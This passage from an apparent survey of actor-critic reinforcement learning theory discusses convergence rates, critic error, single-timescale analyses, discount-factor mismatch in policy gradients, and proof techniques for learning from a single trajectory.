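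E J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ E J(θₖ) + ηₖE‖∇J(θₖ)‖² − ηₖC E‖ωₖ − ω(θₖ)‖ − (L/2)σ²ηₖ².

The constant C combines the factor 1/(1−γ) with the bounds on the features, ∇log π_θ and ∇J. Each update increases J in proportion to the squared gradient norm, but critic error and noise reduce this gain.

Kumar and colleagues derive this inequality, with L in place of L/2, using an auxiliary quantity equal to J(θₖ) minus Lσ² times the sum of all future squared step sizes. At the step size they recommend, ηₖ = k^(−1/2), that sum is 1/k + 1/(k+1) + …, which is infinite, so the auxiliary quantity does not exist. The theorem still holds because the terms from this sum cancel, and the direct derivation above never uses them.

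To get a rate, set ηₖ = k⁻ᵃ, solve the inequality for the squared gradient norm, divide by ηₖ and add up the first K updates. Three terms remain on the right:

- The improvements in J, each divided by its step size, add up to at most a constant times Kᵃ, because J cannot exceed the best achievable return.
- The noise contributes a constant times K¹⁻ᵃ.
- The critic errors contribute a constant times K¹⁻ᵇ, or log K if b = 1.

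Dividing by K shows that the average squared gradient norm is at most a constant times K^(a−1) + K^(−a) + K^(−b). The slowest of these terms determines the rate, so

K = O(ε^(−1/ℓ)), with ℓ = min(a, 1−a, b).

The best choice is a = 1/2. A larger a makes the actor's steps so small that it progresses too slowly, and a smaller a makes them too noisy. At a = 1/2 the theorem gives ε⁻² if b is at least 1/2 and ε^(−1/b) otherwise. For example, if K = 10,000 and all constants equal one, the first two terms are 0.01 each. The critic's term is also 0.01 if b = 1/2, but if b = 1/4 it is 0.1, which is most of the bound.

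K is the number of updates by which the squared gradient norm has been below ε at least once. The algorithm cannot detect when this happens. But the proof bounds the average squared gradient norm over all K updates, so the expected value is small for a policy picked at random from the run.

### Four critics

Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to several policy evaluation methods, taking b for each from earlier work. Besides TD(0), they use gradient temporal-difference learning (GTD), which keeps a running average of the temporal-difference error and changes the weights along the gradient of its square. An accelerated version extrapolates the weights before estimating that error. Both GTD results require the squared error to be strongly convex in the weights, meaning that it rises at least quadratically away from its minimum. The accelerated version requires further smoothness conditions.

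| Critic | States and actions | b | Actor updates | Critic steps | Both at ε = 0.1, constants of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | finite | 1/2 | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | 100 and 5,150 |
| Accelerated GTD | continuous | 2/5 | ε^(−5/2) | ε⁻⁵ | 316 and about 50,000 |
| GTD | continuous | 1/3 | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁶ | 1,000 and 500,500 |
| TD(0) | continuous | 1/4 | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁸ | 10,000 and about 50 million |

The gap between the two TD(0) rows comes mostly from a cautious choice of step size in the continuous case, rather than from continuous spaces being far harder. There, the critic's step size decreases as t^(−σ), and the bound on its mean squared error is K₁exp(−K₂t^(1−σ)) + K₃t^(−σ). Kumar and colleagues keep σ below 1/2 so that the exponential term decays quickly, which limits b to about 1/4. But the exponential term eventually becomes negligible for any σ below 1. At σ = 0.9, b would be 0.45 and the number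 of actor updates would be about ε^(−2.2), after a longer initial phase.

The finite case is less favourable than its exponent suggests. The critic's step size at step t of an inner loop is p/(q + t), with p = 2/(λ(1−γ)) and q = 16/(λ(1−γ)²), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix under the stationary distribution. The user must therefore know λ, or a lower bound on it, for every policy. If λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, then q = 16,000. The error bound is proportional to 1/(q + t), so it barely shrinks during the first few thousand steps of an inner loop. Since the k-th inner loop has about k steps, the bound takes about 16,000 actor updates to halve, and by then the critic has taken about 128 million steps.

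### Counting the critic's steps

The theorem's K counts actor updates. If the k-th update uses k critic steps, the critic takes K(K+1)/2 steps in total, so 100 actor updates need 5,050 critic steps. In the finite TD(0) result, the inner loop has k + 1 steps, which raises the total to 5,150. Kumar and colleagues give the K(K+1)/2 total just after their proof, but their summary of rates uses only K.

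Olshevsky and Gharesifard later listed the rates ε⁻³ and ε⁻²·⁵ unchanged as the paper's sample complexities, next to results measured in samples. In critic steps, the rates become ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁵, and even these are counts of oracle draws, not environment transitions.

TD(0) does not need so many critic steps when samples are independent. The actor's sample is independent of the random scatter in the critic's weights, so only the distance between the *average* weights and ω(θₖ) biases the actor's step. The proof instead bounds this bias by the average distance between ωₖ and ω(θₖ), which includes the scatter. With independent draws, each critic step multiplies the error in the average weights by I + βA_θ, as in the noise-free rule of the previous section, so this error shrinks geometrically at a small constant step size.

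Suppose the critic's average error shrinks by 5% per step from an initial value of one. Then 90 critic steps bring it below 0.01, and 10,000 actor updates require 900,000 critic steps instead of 50 million. Random variation around the average makes the actor's steps noisier, which raises σ² but not the exponent of ε. The total is then ε⁻² up to a logarithmic factor. This argument requires independent samples, because the average error no longer follows the noise-free rule when samples come from a trajectory.

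### The navigation experiment

Kumar and colleagues tested the critics on a task in which a point moves in the plane from (2, 2) to (−2, −2) around a circular obstacle at the origin. Each step has length 0.5, and the policy chooses its direction. The penalty for a step is normally 1, but it is 0.1 within 0.5 of the target and 11 inside the obstacle or more than 4 units from the origin. The critic's features are Gaussian functions centred on a grid, and γ is 0.9. They ran the algorithm 100 times with each critic.

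By the paper's measure of the gradient norm, accelerated GTD converged faster than plain GTD, as the theorem predicts. TD(0) came between them, though the theorem gives it the slowest rate of the three in continuous spaces. The paper suggests this is because the grid of features makes the problem behave more like a finite one.

The methods rank differently by return. Kumar and colleagues count a 200-step trajectory as solved if its total reward is above −180, which requires at least 23 steps near the target. This threshold is easy to meet, since a fairly direct route takes about a dozen steps. GTD met it consistently. Accelerated GTD ended with policies that were on average no better than the initial random one, and TD(0) was again in between. Kumar and colleagues conclude that slower learning may lead to better stationary points.

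The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion because of how it measures convergence. It approximates the gradient norm by how far the sampled direction of movement deviates from the policy's mean direction. This deviation shrinks whenever the policy's parameters grow, because the fixed randomness in the action then has less effect on the direction. A policy that consistently moves in a bad direction therefore counts as converged, even if the gradient of its return is large. Accelerated GTD may have produced such policies without being near a stationary point.

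The experiment also does not test the theorem's sampling assumption. To save computing time, it used every transition from 200-step trajectories instead of drawing samples from the stationary distribution. The critic received ten such trajectories before each actor update throughout training, instead of a growing number, and the actor's step size stayed constant at 10⁻⁴.

### When the critic never catches up

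A double loop uses many samples on each policy, and a two-timescale method slows the actor. By the K^(a−1) term above, if the actor's step size falls like k^(−3/5) instead of k^(−1/2), the average squared gradient norm falls only like K^(−2/5), so bringing it below ε takes on the order of ε⁻²·⁵ iterations. Single-timescale methods avoid both drawbacks. In Olshevsky and Gharesifard's version, the critic and the actor each take one step per iteration, with step sizes βₜ = 1/√t for the critic and αₜ = ρ/√t for the actor, where ρ is a constant.

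When the actor and critic step sizes keep a constant ratio, the proof can no longer treat the critic as nearly converged. Suppose each critic step removes a fraction 0.5βₜ of the critic error, while each actor step moves the critic's target ω(θ) by αₜ. If αₜ = 0.1βₜ, the two effects balance at an error of 0.2, since 0.5βₜ × 0.2 = 0.1βₜ. Shrinking both step sizes together doesn't reduce this error, because it slows the critic and its target equally. In a two-timescale method, the ratio αₜ/βₜ tends to zero, so this error does too. With a constant ratio, the error disappears only if the actor's average update, before multiplication by αₜ, tends to zero. But that update depends on the critic's estimates, so it can remain large even near a stationary point if the critic is wrong.

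An earlier single-timescale analysis, by Di Castro and Meir in 2010, guaranteed convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, even for a critic with perfect features. Fu, Yang and Wang later reached ε⁻² with a critic that solves a least-squares problem at every iteration. Luo and Li point out that this critic must collect on the order of ε⁻¹ transitions and invert a large matrix each time.

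Chen, Sun and Yin (2021), in *Tighter Analysis of Alternating Stochastic Gradient Method for Stochastic Nested Problems*, obtained a sample complexity of ε⁻² for actor-critic with a TD(0) critic and independent samples. They study a general problem in which the objective for one variable, x, depends on y*(x), the solution of a second optimisation problem that changes with x. For actor-critic, x corresponds to the policy parameters and y*(x) to the critic's target. Their algorithm alternates between a fixed number of noisy steps on y and one on x. Earlier work on such simple updates used two timescales and proved only ε⁻²·⁵.

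The improvement comes from the bounded curvature of y*(x), a property that Chen and colleagues call hidden smoothness. The actor's noise moves the critic's target at every step. To first order, this movement is proportional to the noise, so it has mean zero and cancels on average against the critic's current error. The remaining effect comes from the target's curvature and is of order αₜ². A proof that bounds only how fast the target can move cannot use this cancellation and has to include an error term of order αₜ. When the actor and critic step sizes keep a constant ratio, that term is as large as the critic's own correction. Earlier proofs needed two timescales to make it vanish.

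In actor-critic methods, the target ω(θ) varies smoothly with θ only if the stationary distribution μ_θ does too, because the matrix and vector that determine ω(θ) are averages over μ_θ. Luo and Li object that Chen and colleagues' proof assumes, without justification, that the derivative of μ_θ with respect to θ is Lipschitz. Olshevsky and Gharesifard justify this smoothness by deriving the necessary bounds from conditions on the derivatives of the policy and from uniform mixing.

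The proof therefore uses a mixing assumption even though an oracle supplies the samples. In a slowly mixing environment, a small policy change can greatly alter the stationary distribution μ. Suppose the two-state process of the previous section moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.3. Raising the first probability by 0.001 lowers μ(A) only from 0.75 to 0.748. In the slow version, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.003, the same change lowers μ(A) from 0.75 to 0.6. When the features cannot represent the true values exactly, the critic's target depends on μ, so such a policy change can also shift that target substantially.

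### The small-gain argument

The actor and critic depend on each other, so Olshevsky and Gharesifard bound each one's error in terms of the other's. Let X be the mean squared critic error and Y the mean squared gradient norm, both averaged over the second half of a run of T iterations.

The actor's bound follows the argument for gradient ascent with a biased direction, and has the form

Y ≤ u + vX.

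Here u contains the approximation error and terms that fall like 1/√T, and v does not depend on the step sizes.

The critic's bound is harder. In each iteration, the TD(0) step pulls the weights towards the current target, while the actor's step moves the target. The distance it moves depends on the gradient, on the approximation error and on the critic error itself. If the actor's relative speed ρ is small enough, the pull outweighs the part that comes from the critic error, which leaves

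X ≤ p + q√X + rY.

The term p contains the starting error and the noise. The square root comes from terms that multiply the critic error by the target's curvature or by the approximation error. The coefficient r is proportional to ρ, because a slower actor disturbs the critic less.

These bounds seem circular, since each needs the other. The small-gain theorem, a standard tool of control theory, resolves this when the effect of going once round the loop is weak enough. If there were no square root, an increase in X would raise the bound on Y by v times as much, which would raise the bound on X by rv times the original increase. If rv is below one, the effect dies out. To handle the square root, note that q√X is at most X/2 + q²/2. Substituting this into the critic's bound gives X ≤ 2p + q² + 2rY, and inserting the actor's bound gives

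X ≤ (2p + q² + 2ru)/(1 − 2rv), provided that 2rv < 1.

For example, let p = 0.01, q = 0.1, r = 0.1, u = 0.02 and v = 2. Then 2rv = 0.4, so X is at most 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057, and Y is at most about 0.13. If v were 6, 2rv would be 1.2 and the argument would give no bound. Slowing the actor by a constant factor fixes this by reducing r, and both step sizes can still fall like 1/√t. Because p and u fall like 1/√T, the squared gradient norm does too, down to a floor set by the approximation error. This is the ε⁻² rate, with one critic step per actor step.

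### The condition number of the critic

The critic's conditioning determines how much slower the actor must be. The constant c in the assumption eᵀA_θe ≤ −c‖e‖² measures how strongly the average TD(0) step pulls the weights towards their target. Olshevsky and Gharesifard call 2c the critic's condition number. In their proof, r is proportional to ρ/c, so a smaller c requires a proportionally smaller ρ, and therefore a slower actor. The squared gradient norm then falls like 1/(c√T), so reducing it to ε takes on the order of c⁻²ε⁻² iterations.

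Olshevsky and Gharesifard compare this with the other ε⁻² results they know of. They give the corresponding factor as c⁻⁴ for Chen and colleagues' result and c⁻³ for the double-loop method of Xu, Wang and Liang. The last two columns of the table use ε = 0.01 and a value of one for all other constants.

| Analysis | Critic steps per actor step | Samples | c = 0.01 | c = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
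| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | one | c⁻²ε⁻² | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| Xu and colleagues | many | c⁻³ε⁻² | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ |
| Chen and colleagues | a fixed number | c⁻⁴ε⁻² | 10¹² | 10²⁰ |

Values of c this small are common. Suppose the critic is a table with n entries, each too high by x. Then eᵀA_θe is −(1−γ)x² and ‖e‖² is nx², so c can be no larger than (1−γ)/n. With 100 state-action pairs and γ = 0.99, that bound is 0.0001. At ε = 0.01, the dependence on ε, which the papers emphasize, then contributes a factor of 10⁴, while the critic's conditioning contributes at least 10⁸.

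The comparison treats everything except c and ε as constant, which makes all three results look better than they are. For example, Olshevsky and Gharesifard's proof requires ρ to be at most a constant times c/L_ω, where L_ω bounds how fast the critic's target changes with θ. The target depends on the inverse of A_θ, and the derivative of that inverse can be as large as c⁻². If L_ω grows like c⁻², ρ must shrink like c³, and the number of iterations grows like c⁻⁶.

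The two algorithms are almost the same, so the gap between c⁻² and c⁻⁴ does not mean that one is better. Olshevsky and Gharesifard attribute the gap to the style of proof. Chen and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that combines the actor's and the critic's errors and decreases as the algorithm runs. Olshevsky and Gharesifard conjecture that a better Lyapunov function would match their rate. Luo and Li, who also use a Lyapunov function, reach ε⁻² with independent samples and lose only a logarithmic factor when the samples come from a trajectory.

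## What biases the policy gradient, and can the bias be known?

Policy-gradient bias is the difference between the expected update direction and the true gradient. If the actor's states come from d and the critic's features can represent the true values, critic error is the only source of bias. Practical actor-critic methods usually have three more sources.

Let G(ν, V) be the average update direction when the states come from a distribution ν and the values from a function V. In a discounted problem the right direction is G(d, V_θ), the gradient of the normalised return (1−γ)J(θ). A method that learns from a short stretch of trajectory, with critic weights ω, follows G(ν, V_ω) instead, where ν describes the states in that stretch. Changing one ingredient at a time splits the bias into four parts:

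- critic error, from using ω instead of the best weights ω(θ);
- approximation error, from using the best weights instead of the true values V_θ;
- short-stretch bias, from using ν instead of the stationary distribution μ;
- mismatch, from using μ instead of d.

The four parts are vectors and may partly cancel, so adding up their sizes gives an upper bound on the bias.

### Errors from the critic

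More critic steps reduce the critic error, which Kumar and colleagues assume falls like k⁻ᵇ after k steps, but approximation error can remain however many steps the critic takes. Suppose two states have true values of 0 and 10 but the same features. The critic must assign both the same value, so the temporal-difference error can't reflect the gain from moving from the first state to the second.

The size of this floor depends on how much the actor relies on the critic. Dong, Wang and Cui (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory*, divide a trajectory into frames of T steps. For each step, the actor adds up the discounted rewards until the end of the frame and uses the critic to value the frame's last state. It also subtracts the critic's estimate for the current state, which doesn't change the average direction because the estimate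 depends only on the state. The critic's errors therefore enter the average direction with a mean weight of γ(1−γᵀ)/((1−γ)T). At γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.99 for one-step frames, 0.63 for 100 steps and 0.10 for 1,000 steps. Longer frames thus reduce the bias from both kinds of critic error, even if the critic never improves.

### The missing discount factor

In a discounted problem, the actor's update from step t of an episode should carry a factor γᵗ, which gives the states of the episode the weights they have in d. Most code omits this factor. It stores the steps of recent trajectories in a buffer and samples from them uniformly. At γ = 0.99, step 500 should count 0.0066 times as much as the first step, but in practice it counts just as much. With enough data, the states in the buffer follow μ. (In a task with episodes, this is the μ of a process that restarts whenever an episode ends.)

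*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) showed that several popular discounted algorithms were biased, although their designers had claimed otherwise. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library, and found that all of them omit the factor. Only one of the eight original papers points this out.

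Dong and colleagues give an example in which the mismatch is easy to calculate. There are two states, 0 and 1, and the agent's action a is its next state. It starts in state 0 and receives the reward (s − 0.75)a. The policy chooses action 1 with the same probability p in both states, and its single parameter is the log-odds of p. The state distribution reaches μ after one step, so slow mixing plays no part. The three directions are:

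| Direction | Formula | At γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the normalised discounted return | p(1−p)(2γp − 0.75) | −1/16 |
| Usual update, with exact values | p(1−p)((1+γ)p − 0.75) | 0 |
| Gradient of the average reward | p(1−p)(2p − 0.75) | +1/16 |

The usual update lies exactly halfway between the two gradients. From p = 0.6, it pushes p towards 1, where the normalised discounted return is −0.25. The correct gradient pushes p towards 0, where the return is 0. More data would not correct this error, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

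### Why the average-reward objective has no mismatch

The policy gradient theorem for average reward uses states drawn from μ, and a long trajectory supplies them without reweighting. If the critic estimates average-reward values, there is no mismatch, but the other three kinds of bias remain.

Practical code usually combines states from μ with a discounted critic. To see what this does in a continuing task, average the discounted recursion for ∇V_θ over μ, as in the proof of the average-reward theorem. The result is

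G(μ, V_θ) = (1−γ) E[∇V_θ(s)], with s from μ.

The average reward equals (1−γ)E[V_θ(s)] under the same distribution, μ. The usual update is therefore the gradient of the average reward with μ held fixed, so it omits the policy's effect on how often the agent visits each state.

This formula helps to explain an early result in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, which proves that the biased discounted algorithms are unbiased for average reward in a certain set of decision processes. In these processes, the state distribution does not depend on the policy, so holding μ fixed leaves nothing out of the gradient. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) describe this as a strong condition in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*.

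Whether omitting γᵗ from the policy gradient update is a mistake depends on the objective. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update, which omits it, as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. For that objective, omitting γᵗ is correct, and the bias comes from the discounted critic.

### An update that is not a gradient

Nota and Thomas proved that the usual update is not, in general, the exact gradient of any other objective. If it were, standard convergence theorems would apply to that objective.

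Their example has two decisions in a row, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it chooses action a₁ both times. It does so with probability σ(θ₁) at the first decision and σ(θ₂) at the second, where σ is the logistic function. The usual update is

(γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)).

If this were the gradient of a smooth function, differentiating the first component with respect to θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating the second with respect to θ₁, because the order of differentiation wouldn't matter. The two derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ for every γ below 1.

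The bias is harmless here, though. The true discounted gradient has the same first component as the usual update, and its second component is γ times the usual one. For any positive γ, both directions raise both parameters, and the usual update takes larger steps in θ₂. Similarly, Nota and Thomas note that the average update of TD(0) is not generally a gradient either, yet it converges when its states come from μ.

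In another of their examples, the usual update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent makes two decisions that matter, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing a₁ at both. At the first decision, a₁ gives a reward of 1 and a₂ gives −1. At the second, a₁ gives −2 followed by 100, while a₂ gives 2 followed by −100. Always choosing a₁ is best.

At γ = 0, the critic estimates only immediate rewards. The first decision contributes 2p(1−p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1−p), so p falls towards zero. The discounted return approaches −1 and the undiscounted return approaches −99, which are their lowest possible values. With the factor γᵗ, the second contribution would vanish and p would rise.

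For general γ, the usual update in this example is p(1−p)(200γ − 2), which has the wrong sign only when γ is below 0.01. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if the horizon is long enough.

Their theorem covers exact on-policy updates that sum the contributions from a whole episode. They clarify in the October 2026 revision of their paper that the theorem does not automatically extend to natural gradients, replay buffers or entropy bonuses, so it doesn't show that all eight algorithms in the survey fail to follow a gradient.

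### Global convergence despite the bias

The harmful examples share one parameter between states, whereas a tabular policy has separate parameters for each state. With a tabular softmax policy, the exact update for action a in state s is proportional to d(s)π(a|s)A(s,a), and the usual update is proportional to μ(s)π(a|s)A(s,a). The two always have the same sign, so the mismatch only changes the size of the steps in each state.

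*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual update then reaches the best achievable return. This holds for softmax tables and tables of action probabilities, with any constant step size. Every state must have a positive probability of being the start state. In continuing tasks, every policy must also produce a chain that is irreducible (it can reach every state from every other) and aperiodic (it does not cycle with a fixed period). In episodic tasks, every policy must eventually end the episode.

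The proof builds on a theorem by Laroche and Tachet des Combes that allows almost any weights on the states, as long as each state's weights add up to infinity over the run. The conditions on the environment keep μ(s) above a positive constant for every state and policy, so this sum is infinite. The result is consistent with Nota and Thomas because an update can improve a policy without being a gradient.

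The latest version of the analysis also compares the speeds of the two updates. For softmax tables with one best action in each state, the shortfall in return eventually falls like C/t after t updates. At equal step sizes, the ratio of the usual update's C to the exact update's C is

the average over all states of d(s)/μ(s), under the optimal policy.

The action probabilities in a state converge at a speed proportional to the state's weight in the update, but the state's effect on the return is proportional to d(s). The usual update is therefore slow if it gives little weight to states that matter for the return. For the earlier two-state process with μ(A) = 0.75, at γ = 0.9, the ratio is 0.93 if almost every run starts in A and 1.22 if almost every run starts in B, so the bias can speed up learning or slow it down.

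These results describe exact average updates, so they don't say how many samples a learner needs.

### Policies that share parameters

For general policies, Wang and colleagues bound the mismatch instead of showing that it is harmless. In a continuing task, suppose that the state distribution after t steps is within Dβᵗ of μ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of states. Averaging this bound over the random time in the definition of d shows that d is within D(1−γ)/(1−βγ) of μ, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

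The mismatch becomes small only when the discounting horizon 1/(1−γ) is long compared with the mixing time, so how close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment. If β = 0.6, the factor (1−γ)/(1−βγ) is 0.22 at γ = 0.9 and 0.025 at γ = 0.99. If β = 0.996, the factor is 0.97 and 0.72 at the same values of γ, and it doesn't fall to 0.20 until γ = 0.999.

The resulting error in the normalised gradient is also at most a constant times 1−γ. In a continuing task, the normalised gradient is 1−γ times the gradient of J. The bound on the error in the gradient of J therefore doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1, although the gradient itself may grow like 1/(1−γ).

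If J is smooth and the step sizes are small enough, the lower limit of the squared norm of the normalised gradient is of order (1−γ)². An earlier version of the paper proved only order 1−γ for continuing tasks. Like the early theory of Konda and Tsitsiklis, a lower limit doesn't give the number of updates needed to get there.

### Does restoring the factor help?

Zhang and colleagues tested the missing factor with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained simulated robots and averaged 30 runs for each setting. They offer two interpretations, depending on the objective, of why the usual practice works.

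In the first, the goal is the undiscounted return, yet standard PPO always did best with a critic discount below 1. Part of the reason is lower variance, since the critic's training targets depend less on distant random rewards. But a discount below 1 still did better when the critic learned from one-step targets, which are less noisy.

To look for another cause, Zhang and colleagues trained critics without discounting to predict the rewards of only the next H steps. An intermediate H usually worked best. When the network learned all horizons up to 1,024 steps at once, whatever the value of H, the longest was almost always among the best. They conclude that long horizons make it harder for the network's lower layers to learn useful features, and that discounting adds bias but reduces both variance and this difficulty.

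In the second interpretation, the goal is the discounted return, so omitting γᵗ causes the bias. Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with DisPPO, a version that restores γᵗ, on 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. PPO still achieved a higher discounted return in 8 of the 12.

They suggest that late steps act as an auxiliary task, which improves the network's features even though those steps barely affect the objective. To test this, they built AuxPPO, which has two policy outputs on top of shared layers. The output that controls the robot learns with weights γᵗ, and the other learns with weights 1−γᵗ. Late steps can then affect behaviour almost entirely through the shared layers. AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all 8 of those tasks and roughly matched PPO in 5 of them.

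They then reversed the sign of the reward after γᵗ fell below 0.05, which happens at step 59 when γ = 0.95. In a full 1,000-step episode, PPO takes about 94% of its updates from steps with reversed rewards, which contribute little to the discounted return. PPO did much worse than DisPPO and AuxPPO in 10 of the 12 tasks. Omitting the factor seems to help when the policy learns the same behavior from late steps as from early ones, and to hurt otherwise.

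Restoring the factor γᵗ also wastes data. If steps were independent, an average with these weights over a long trajectory would be about as noisy as an unweighted average of (1+γ)/(1−γ) steps, which is 199 steps at γ = 0.99 and 19 at γ = 0.9, however long the trajectory. The extra noise may explain part of PPO's advantage in the three tasks where AuxPPO didn't match it.

Wang and colleagues compared biased and corrected neural-network methods on two small grid worlds and on Acrobot, in which the agent must swing a two-link pendulum up to a target height. Acrobot has continuous states, so their theorems don't cover it. As the discount factor γ approached 1, the learning curves with and without the correction generally became more similar, and the difference between the two gradient estimates, computed on the same training run, generally shrank. At lower discount factors the biased method could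 learn faster, but in some settings of one grid world the corrected method improved faster at first.

*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) proposes a correction that depends on the state instead of the time step and in theory equals the ratio of d(s) to μ(s). Wang and colleagues explain that the method trains an extra network on time-stamped data to estimate this ratio, which gives less noisy updates than weighting by γᵗ does. The learned ratio can be wrong, so the method may replace a known source of bias with an unknown one.

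### Bias on a single trajectory

Dong and colleagues bound all four parts of the bias for an agent that never restarts. Each frame begins where the previous one ended, and the actor makes one update per frame. It uses the critic from the previous frame, so the critic's errors don't depend on the random events of the current one.

They separate the mismatch from a frame bias, which combines the short-stretch bias with the effects of both critic errors. The frame bias is at most

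R_π(4R_rτ + γE)/((1−γ)T).

Here R_r bounds the rewards, R_π bounds the size of ∇log π, E is the critic's largest value error, and τ is the number of steps after which the state distribution is within 1/4 of μ under any policy. With a perfect critic, the bound is 4τ/T times R_rR_π/(1−γ), the paper's upper limit on the size of the gradient. If τ = 50, the bound is 1% of that limit for frames of T = 20,000 steps.

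The actor is updated using momentum, a running average of past update directions. Ordinary momentum lags because its older directions were computed for older policies. Dong and colleagues correct for this by also computing the direction for the previous policy on the current frame, using importance weights. The difference between the two directions estimates how much the direction has changed, and the algorithm adds this difference to the momentum.

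This correction could have made the mismatch accumulate. Let B_k be the mismatch at update k and η the share of the old momentum that the algorithm keeps. The total mismatch in the momentum is

ηᵏ⁻¹B₁ + Σⱼ ηᵏ⁻ʲ(Bⱼ − ηBⱼ₋₁), summed from j = 2 to k.

All terms cancel except B_k, so only the current policy's mismatch remains. Bounding each change in the mismatch separately would lose this cancellation. For a million updates, the schedule sets η to 0.9999, and the separate bounds would limit the accumulated error only to about 20,000 times the largest mismatch.

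The average gradient norm over K updates is then at most a floor plus a transient that goes to zero as K grows. The transient is of order K^(−1/3) with normalised steps, whose length doesn't depend on the size of the momentum, and K^(−1/4) with unnormalised steps. If all constants equal one, reducing the transient to 0.01 takes 10⁶ updates with normalised steps and 10⁸ with unnormalised steps. Both rates are for the norm itself, so the slower one corresponds to the familiar ε⁻² for the squared norm.

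For a fixed T, the floor contains the mismatch and terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/T, so as frames get longer, only the mismatch remains. Dong and colleagues therefore describe their result as a guarantee up to this error, not as convergence to a stationary point of J. They say that removing the mismatch requires a different way of sampling, since a better actor update can't do it.

The faster rate in K does not necessarily save data, because K updates use (K+1)T transitions and T must grow like 1/ε to reduce the frame bias to ε. With tuned settings, the bounds give ε^(−9/2) transitions for normalised steps with momentum. Without momentum and with frames of order ε⁻² steps, they give ε⁻⁴, which is fewer. Neither count includes the mismatch.

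### What a learner can know about its bias

If the exact bias were known, a learner could subtract it and follow the true gradient. These analyses assume or prove only that part of the bias shrinks at a certain rate or stays below some bound, and none assumes that the exact bias is known.

| Source of bias | Effect of more data | Floor | What the learner can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic error | shrinks with more critic training | none if the critic catches up | a rate; the best weights are unknown |
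| Approximation error | none on the error itself; long frames reduce its effect | yes, for a fixed frame length | a bound, if it can assume one for the features |
| Short stretches | shrinks like 1/T | yes, for a fixed frame length | a bound, if it knows the mixing time |
| Mismatch between μ and d | none | yes, unless the effects of the mismatch cancel | a noisy estimate, from reweighted data |

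The mismatch is the easiest part of the bias to estimate. An agent that can restart can compute its update with and without γᵗ and compare the two, as Wang and colleagues did. The estimate is noisy, and it uses the learned critic instead of the true values.

The critic error is harder to measure, but the learner can compute a bound on one part of it. Dong and colleagues' critic approximately solves a system of linear equations, and the learner can monitor the numerical error of that solution during training. The error from having only T samples remains unknown, and its bound depends on the mixing time. A learner could also check its critic against long sums of sampled rewards, but if it had enough of these sums, it would have little need for a critic.

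Upper bounds can be much larger than the actual bias. One bound on the mismatch is 2R_rR_π/(1−γ) times the total variation distance between μ and d. In Dong and colleagues' two-state example at p = 0.5, this bound is 0.75, twelve times the actual mismatch of 1/16.

The decay rate of the bias alone is even less informative. If Kumar and colleagues' bound L₁k⁻ᵇ holds with b = 1/2, the bound after 10,000 critic steps is 0.01 for L₁ = 1 but 1 for L₁ = 100. Without L₁, b isn't enough to determine whether the current update points in roughly the right direction.

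## What changes when all the data come from one unbroken trajectory?

On a single trajectory, the agent's next state depends on actions chosen by its recent policies, which were updated using earlier states. *Global Convergence of the ODE Limit for Online Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Wang and Sirignano, 2021) describes this as a feedback loop between the data and the learning algorithm.

Suppose a few high rewards in state A have just pushed the policy towards staying in A. The current parameters θ then carry information about where the agent is, because it is more likely to be in A than it would be under the stationary distribution μ_θ. When the policy is fixed, a proof only has to deal with the correlation between the sample and the critic's weights. When the actor is also learning, the sample is correlated with the policy too, and every actor step changes the stationary distribution that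 the state distribution should approach.

### Comparing the agent with a frozen copy

*A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) handles both problems with one technique. It studies the classic average-reward algorithm with two timescales, which uses one transition per iteration from one trajectory. It builds on Bhandari and colleagues' analysis of TD(0) and on later work by Zou and colleagues, who introduced the frozen policy.

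The aim is to bound the average of eᵀw, the product of critic error and noise that vanishes on average when samples are independent. On a trajectory, the proof takes four steps:

1. Replace the current parameters in eᵀw by those of τ steps ago, θ′ and ω′. This changes the result by at most a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since then. The new parameters do not depend on the last τ transitions.
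2. Imagine a copy of the agent that starts τ steps ago in the same state and keeps the policy θ′. The agent and the copy act alike at first, and then their policies drift apart. The distributions of their current states differ by at most the sum of the policy differences along the way.
3. The copy follows a single policy, so its state distribution approaches μ_θ′. By uniform ergodicity, the remaining distance is at most mρ^τ, for constants m and ρ < 1.
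4. If the copy's state came exactly from μ_θ′, the noise would average to zero.

The average of eᵀw is therefore at most

C₁(τ+1)‖θₜ − θ′‖ + C₂mρ^(τ−1) + C₃‖ωₜ − ω′‖.

Looking further back shrinks the middle term but gives the parameters more time to change. Wu and colleagues choose the smallest τ for which mρ^(τ−1) is no larger than either the actor's step size α or the critic's step size β. Because ρ^τ falls geometrically, τ grows only like log T over a run of T steps. The bias is then of order τ²α + τβ, so it vanishes almost as fast as the ordinary noise term, which is of order β.

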